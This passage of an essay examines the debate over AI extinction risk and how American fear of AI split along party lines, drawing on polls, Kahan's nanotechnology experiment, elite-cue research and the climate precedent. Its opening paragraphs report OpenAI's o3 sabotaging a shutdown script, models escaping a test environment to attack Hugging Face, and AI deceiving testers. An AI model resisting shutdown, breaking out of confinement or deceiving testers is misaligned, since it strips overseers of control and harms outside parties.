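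The other main claim they dispute is that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft is too strong to switch off and too weak to conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can see problems and correct them. Whether that stage will last long enough is an open question in the dispute. It depends on how quickly AI improves, so the argument is weaker if companies use AI to speed up AI research.

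The complaint about falsifiability is partly right. Both sides would predict good behaviour now, as with the machine in *AI 2027*, so it can't settle the dispute. But Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does predict that in the middle stage, systems will sometimes cheat, resist shutdown or break out of their confines when this helps them finish a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in a small share of tests, and in 2026 other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Barnett and colleagues had written that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that remains true. Still, the attack gives their opponents' view some support.

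Barnett and colleagues could answer that such behaviour is human, not alien, as they say of the examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. For instance, the book cites a chatbot that praised Hitler, and they note that Hitler was a real person. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a human who became superintelligent and kept ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous, so the danger doesn't depend on the machine being alien. Another reader thought it unreasonable to demand evidence of behaviour that, according to the argument, only very capable systems would show.

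The optimistic theory has the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. On this view, every failure short of catastrophe is another problem that developers have noticed and can fix. The Hugging Face attack fits this view, and so would a worse attack next year. Only a catastrophe would clearly refute it, and by then it would be too late. To avoid this, its defenders would have to say in advance which failures would change their minds, for example a system that kept deceiving its testers after several attempts to train the deception out.

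Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made a wider version of the complaint after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found bold claims with little support, definitions of AI that treat it as a human-like rival, and little about the companies, power supplies and institutions that any future AI would need. They concluded that we can't prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Their criticism of the literature is useful, especially the point about infrastructure, which resembles Pinker's. But they searched only for papers that focus on existential risk, so their method could not find unsupported claims that things will turn out fine. A forecast that society will adapt to machines more capable than people can also be judged only by how plausible it is.

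## How fear of AI divided Americans by politics

Fear of AI did not divide Americans much by politics before officials took up the charge of pessimism. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

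Conservatives were about as worried about AI in 2026 as they had been three years earlier, so the figures don't show that Trump's supporters stopped worrying because he called the danger a hoax. They don't show that liberals were reacting to his posts of 14 September either, because they compare two moments three years apart, and Democrats had begun to view AI less favourably months before the posts. In a YouGov poll in February and March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 53 percent of Republican voters viewed AI favourably and 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

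Democrats and Republicans were still about equally worried about extinction that spring. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens its usual question about AI ending the human race, and 52 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of independents were very or somewhat concerned. With about 360 Democrats and 310 Republicans in the sample, chance could produce a gap of seven or eight points, so the four-point gap means little. The contrast with September also comes partly from the categories used, since many Democrats don't call themselves liberals.

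The total share of adults who were concerned was almost the same after three years. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46 percent of 20,810 adults said in April 2023 that they were concerned. The figure fell to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and was back at 45 percent in April 2026. AI improved enormously over those years, so most people who answered were probably not following the technology closely.

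Meanwhile, an age gap in concern disappeared. When YouGov repeated its question with 1,000 citizens in April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people over 65. By 2026 the figures were 43 percent for the younger group and 44 percent for the older. The political gap of 2026 may not last either.

### The gap used to run the other way

In 2023 Trump's voters were more worried about AI than Biden's, but by 2026 they were less worried than Kamala Harris's. Business Insider reported a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 70 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI put civilization at risk, compared with 60 percent of Biden's voters. In September 2026, Politico found that 70 percent of Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans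 see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Four more polls help to date the change. The parties were almost level in a YouGov survey of August 2023, which the Miami radio station WIOD reported in *Poll* (2023), and in YouGov's poll of April 2026. They were also almost level in a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which called AI a relatively nonpartisan issue. YouGov ran the fourth poll for *The Economist* a few days after Trump's posts and describes it in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

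| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI puts civilization at risk | 60% | 70% |
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the human race | 75% | 78% |
| April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% |
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
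| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The rows for May 2023 and for 13–15 September compare voters for each party's presidential candidate. The rest compare people by party.

The polls in the table asked different questions on different dates, so they don't show that the country split in a week. Nearly everyone will agree that AI is at least somewhat risky, so the Wisconsin question could not have shown differences in how strongly people felt. "Very serious" is a much higher bar, and the 24-point gap on that answer may have existed, unmeasured, in July. The *Economist* question also covers AI's risks in general, including jobs and misinformation. Only a poll that asked the same people the same question before and after 14 September could show what Trump's posts did. Politico polled from the 13th to the 15th, so its sample mixes people who had seen the posts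 with people who had not.

The reversal since 2023 gives some support to the view that fear of AI reflects a general mood. Americans tend to be gloomier about the country when the other party holds the White House. Trump's voters were more afraid of AI than Harris's when Biden was president, and less afraid when Trump was. If that explains the reversal, some of what pollsters record as fear of AI is unhappiness about who is in power.

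It can't be the whole cause, because conservatives' answers to YouGov's question did not become less fearful after their side won. Who governs also affects how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects the government to restrain AI companies has less reason to worry than someone who has just heard the president say that he is the only guardrail AI needs.

### Danger, rules and China

Politico's poll is the most useful of the autumn because it asked about policy as well as fear. Public First, a London polling firm not connected to the American super PAC network of the same name, conducted it online among 2,064 adults. Seventeen percent said it was almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate.

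Few of the 17 percent can have meant it literally, since that would put them far above most specialists. In a May and June survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Opinions held this weakly are the easiest for a political leader to change.

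Two weeks after Politico, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The figure is higher than YouGov's partly because people can be concerned about what AI "could potentially" do without expecting it to happen, whereas YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race.

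People can divide on whether the danger from AI is real, whether the government should regulate it, or whether the United States should slow down if China does not, without dividing on the other two.

There is hardly a partisan split on regulating AI. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent against. If Republicans were 30 percent of adults and all of the remaining 14 percent were Republicans, a little over half of Republicans would still be in favour, so majority support in both parties is almost certain. Between 17 February and 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 citizens whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said it had, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In YouGov's April poll, 75 percent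 wanted more regulation and 4 percent wanted less.

By October the complaint extended to Trump. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought his administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. The AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of Americans think so.

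People can support rules for AI without believing it will cause human extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. A voter who has never heard of misaligned superintelligence may want safety standards because of scams, surveillance or engineered germs.

The parties differ on whether to slow AI development. In Politico's poll, 48 percent of respondents said that AI was good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. Harris voters were more likely to choose a pause than Trump voters, by 58 percent to 44. Since 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15 percent saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Among Trump voters, that share was at least 16 percent.

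*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and that Trump's voters in particular cared about keeping the lead. Many of them were probably thinking about China. Someone who wants to keep the lead can be just as afraid of AI as someone who wants to stop, but doubt, as Vance did when he discussed *AI 2027*, that China would stop too. To separate the fear from the strategy, a pollster would have to ask whether people would accept a pause that China had also accepted and that inspectors could verify.

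Politico also asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-two percent said they would stop and hope that other laboratories would do the same. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that this included 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans, and concludes that an anti-AI presidential candidate would crush a pro-AI one. That conclusion is premature, because the question told people to assume there were signs of danger, and a voter who would stop on seeing them may still doubt that anyone has. Only 6 percent of voters rank AI near the top of their concerns, so few would choose a president based on it.

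Most Americans have not accepted the theory, popular among critics on the left, that AI leaders' warnings of human extinction are a sales pitch. About half of Politico's respondents believed the warnings were sincere, and 26 percent thought they were marketing. Quinnipiac found that only 24 percent have some or a lot of trust in AI leaders. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans distrust the heads of AI companies but think their warnings are sincere.

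### Kahan's nanotechnology experiment

Political scientists and psychologists have two main accounts of how a technical question comes to divide people by politics. The older one is the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people choose which dangers to fear according to the way of life they want to defend. In their theory, someone who dislikes inequality and big business will readily believe that factories are poisoning the rivers, because the belief justifies restraining business, and someone who prizes private enterprise will doubt it for the same reason.

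Douglas and Wildavsky's theory resembles the charge of pessimism, since it also explains a fear by the kind of person who feels it. They were writing largely about the American environmental movement and were not very sympathetic to it. Wildavsky later argued for resilience over prevention, as Adam Thierer does for AI. But the theory applies to calm as much as to fear. If an egalitarian worries about a factory because of egalitarianism, then an individualist is unworried because of individualism, and neither attitude is evidence of whether the factory is polluting the river.

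Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and four colleagues tested the theory in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. They chose nanotechnology because few people had an opinion about it. More than 80 percent of their roughly 1,850 American subjects had heard little or nothing of it. The researchers measured each person's values on two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They then randomly split the subjects into two groups. One group said whether nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks without reading anything about its effects. The other answered the same question after reading two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

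People who had read the balanced text were much more divided by their values than people who had read nothing. Among those who had read nothing, about 61 percent of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who had read the text, about 86 percent of hierarchical individualists and 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians thought so. These figures are a statistical model's estimates for typical members of each group, not simple counts.

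The subjects drew different lessons from the text because they weighed its paragraphs on benefits and risks differently. Suppose two readers read the whole text, each starting at even odds that the benefits outweigh the risks. One trusts industry and treats the paragraph on benefits as strong evidence, which multiplies the odds by 4, and the paragraph on risks as weak evidence, which divides them by 1.5. This reader ends at odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent. The other distrusts industry, weighs the paragraphs the opposite way, and ends at 27 percent.

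Kahan's explanation of the weights is that a person's opinion about nanotechnology has no effect on nanotechnology, but may affect how friends and colleagues see them. Believing what their group believes does them no harm and avoids trouble. This is sensible for each person, but it means a whole population can go on misreading the evidence.

Kahan and his colleagues also found in their experiment that people who already favour new technology were more likely to have read about nanotechnology. This explained why people who knew more about nanotechnology had liked it more in earlier surveys, a pattern that had suggested education would win the public over.

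If the two cultural groups in the experiment were equally large, average support would have fallen only modestly, from 61 percent to about 55 percent, despite a 63-point gap between the groups. In an AI poll in April 2023, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Some 57 percent supported a pause when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it quoted the fears of the technology leaders who had asked for one, and 60 percent when it also quoted critics who thought the leaders' letter overstated the risks. YouGov reasonably concluded that the wording had little effect on total support, but this doesn't rule out shifts in opposite directions among different groups of respondents.

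One result in the same poll does look like Kahan's pattern. Frequent users of AI were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, but also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure.

The theory has weaknesses. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that cultural values explain only a small part of the differences in how people see risks. Nanotechnology also never became a partisan issue in the United States, even as Americans learned more about it, so the division in Kahan's experiment did not appear in the country at large. Kahan came to stress that most technologies don't divide people. He thought division starts when something outside the science turns a position into a badge of group membership. His standard example was the vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Its maker campaigned for state laws requiring it for schoolgirls, and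 a fight over sex and parental rights followed. The hepatitis B vaccine also protects against a sexually transmitted disease, but children got it at ordinary doctor's visits and it caused no such fight.

AI fit the theory poorly up to 2025. The spring of 2023 brought the letter calling for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction and a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, but polls that summer found the two parties about equally worried. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, surveyed Americans about 16 worries about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination, as the cultural theory would predict. All the personal traits in the researchers' model together explained only 8 percent of the variation, and only spirituality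 and being a woman contributed noticeably.

### Following the leader

The other account is that people take their positions from politicians they trust. Political scientists call these politicians' signals "elite cues." Most voters lack the time to study banking law or trade policy, so copying a leader who shares their values is a reasonable shortcut, though it works badly when the leader is wrong.

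Experiments show how far party loyalty can shape people's views on policy. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a description of a welfare policy and told them which party backed it. Liberals supported a harsh policy when they thought Democrats did, and conservatives supported a generous one when they thought Republicans did. Most of them said the content of the policy had persuaded them. In a similar study published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a conservative position and others that he supported the liberal position on the same issue. On average, Republicans moved towards the position they were told he held.

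If this account is right, the parties should divide over AI after their leaders do, and the people who follow politics most closely should move first. The order of events fits. Vance mocked hand-wringing about safety in February 2025, the White House quarrelled with Anthropic that October, and Trump began calling fear of AI a hoax in September 2026. Polls showed no division in October 2025, Democrats less favourable to AI by the spring of 2026, and a wide gap between the parties on "very serious" risks in the week after Trump's hoax posts.

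The direction of the change fits this explanation less well. If Republicans had copied Trump, conservatives' concern should have fallen, but YouGov found it almost unchanged, at 45 percent and then 44. Experiments published in 2012 by the political scientist Stephen Nicholson suggest a reason. People were not much persuaded by hearing that their own party's leader supported a policy, but they turned against a policy when the other side's leader supported it. An unpopular president who embraces AI, with technology billionaires beside him, could therefore frighten liberals about AI without reassuring conservatives.

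In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, and in September people inside the industry gave alarming interviews. Another possibility is that these events would have worried everyone, but Trump's reassurance cancelled the effect among his own supporters and left conservatives' figures unchanged. Both this explanation and Nicholson's leave liberals worried and conservatives unmoved, so YouGov's figures can't distinguish between them.

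An experiment could test whether Kahan is right or people are following leaders. Researchers would randomly assign people to read nothing, a balanced page on AI and extinction, Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, or both texts. If Kahan is right, the gap between political groups should open among those who read only the balanced page. If people are following leaders, it should open only among those who read Trump's claim, and the researchers could see whether Republicans or Democrats had moved. Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 experiments tested the distraction theory, so we can't use them to choose between these two explanations.

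Whichever mechanism is at work, calling the fear a hoax or a conspiracy of traitors encourages people to treat their opinion of AI as a sign of loyalty. The charge of pessimism holds that people fear AI because of who they are. A president who makes this charge gives people a reason to base their opinion of AI on who they are, which makes the charge more accurate.

### Bannon, Beck and the left

Voters have begun to divide by party over AI, but the parties' best-known figures on the issue divide less neatly. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and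 Prince Harry.

Bannon has continued to attack the administration's AI policy from the right. His programme, *War Room*, has had an editor who covers transhumanism and treats it as an assault on humanity as God made it. So some of Trump's most loyal supporters accuse AI's builders of anti-humanism, while Thiel makes nearly the same accusation against people who want to restrain those builders.

Some Republican officeholders have also broken with their party on AI. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress in June 2025 against the proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the amendment that removed it. She was worried partly about the proposal's effect on Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal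 introduced a bill that would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release.

These conservatives' reasons include religion, concern for children and jobs, and long-standing resentment of big technology companies. Few of them talk much about instrumental convergence. Bannon's signature shows that a person can want to halt superintelligence without sharing the politics or temperament of an AI safety researcher.

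Several of the most prominent left-wing writers on AI reject talk of extinction. Gebru and Torres trace it to eugenics, Bender objects to the people whom journalists treat as experts on it, and Seymour thinks it helps sell AI. Yet liberals are the most worried group in the country. Either liberal voters don't read these writers, which is likely, or they take from them a general distrust of AI companies that makes warnings of catastrophe easier to believe.

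The cultural theory explains these alliances better than a left-right scale does. Kahan's two scales sort people into four groups, and AI seems to offend two of them. Hierarchical communitarians see a threat to family, faith and the human place in creation, and egalitarian communitarians see billionaires taking people's jobs. Individualists are the natural defenders of fast AI development, and Andreessen's manifesto states their creed almost purely. If this is right, pollsters who report answers only by party are averaging Republicans who think like Bannon with Republicans who think like Andreessen. That would help explain why Republican opinion moved so little while the party's leaders were arguing.

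Until recently neither party had claimed the issue. In the Fox News poll of April 2026, 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken around the beginning of March. In that survey, 57 percent thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to deal with it.

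### The climate precedent

Americans divided this way earlier over global warming. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In the late 1990s a little under half of Republicans and about the same share of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans thought so. As with AI, most of the change was among Democrats.

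The sociologists Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle later studied what changed American concern about climate change between 2001 and 2013. They found that statements by political leaders and the amount of media coverage mattered a good deal, and that extreme weather mattered little. Trump has linked climate change and AI by listing the "Global Warming Scam" beside the AI hoax, so voters who know their side's view of one have a hint about its view of the other.

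The disputes over AI and global warming differ in big ways. Oil companies spent years funding doubt about global warming, whereas the heads of the largest AI companies are among those raising the alarm. Distrust of corporations therefore gives an American reason to believe the warnings about the climate and reason to doubt those about AI. Climate scientists also agree overwhelmingly that people are warming the planet, and they have more than a century of temperature records. AI researchers disagree widely about extinction and have no comparable measurements of how close it is. A Republican who doubts that AI will kill everyone is therefore not rejecting a scientific consensus, unlike one who denies that people are warming the planet.

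A partisan split over AI could still make policy as unstable as it has made climate policy. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of its main tax credits. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. A formal treaty to limit advanced AI, which MIRI and some others want, would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, and neither party has come near that number of seats in decades. The Chinese government would know before signing that an agreement made by one president alone could end with the next election.
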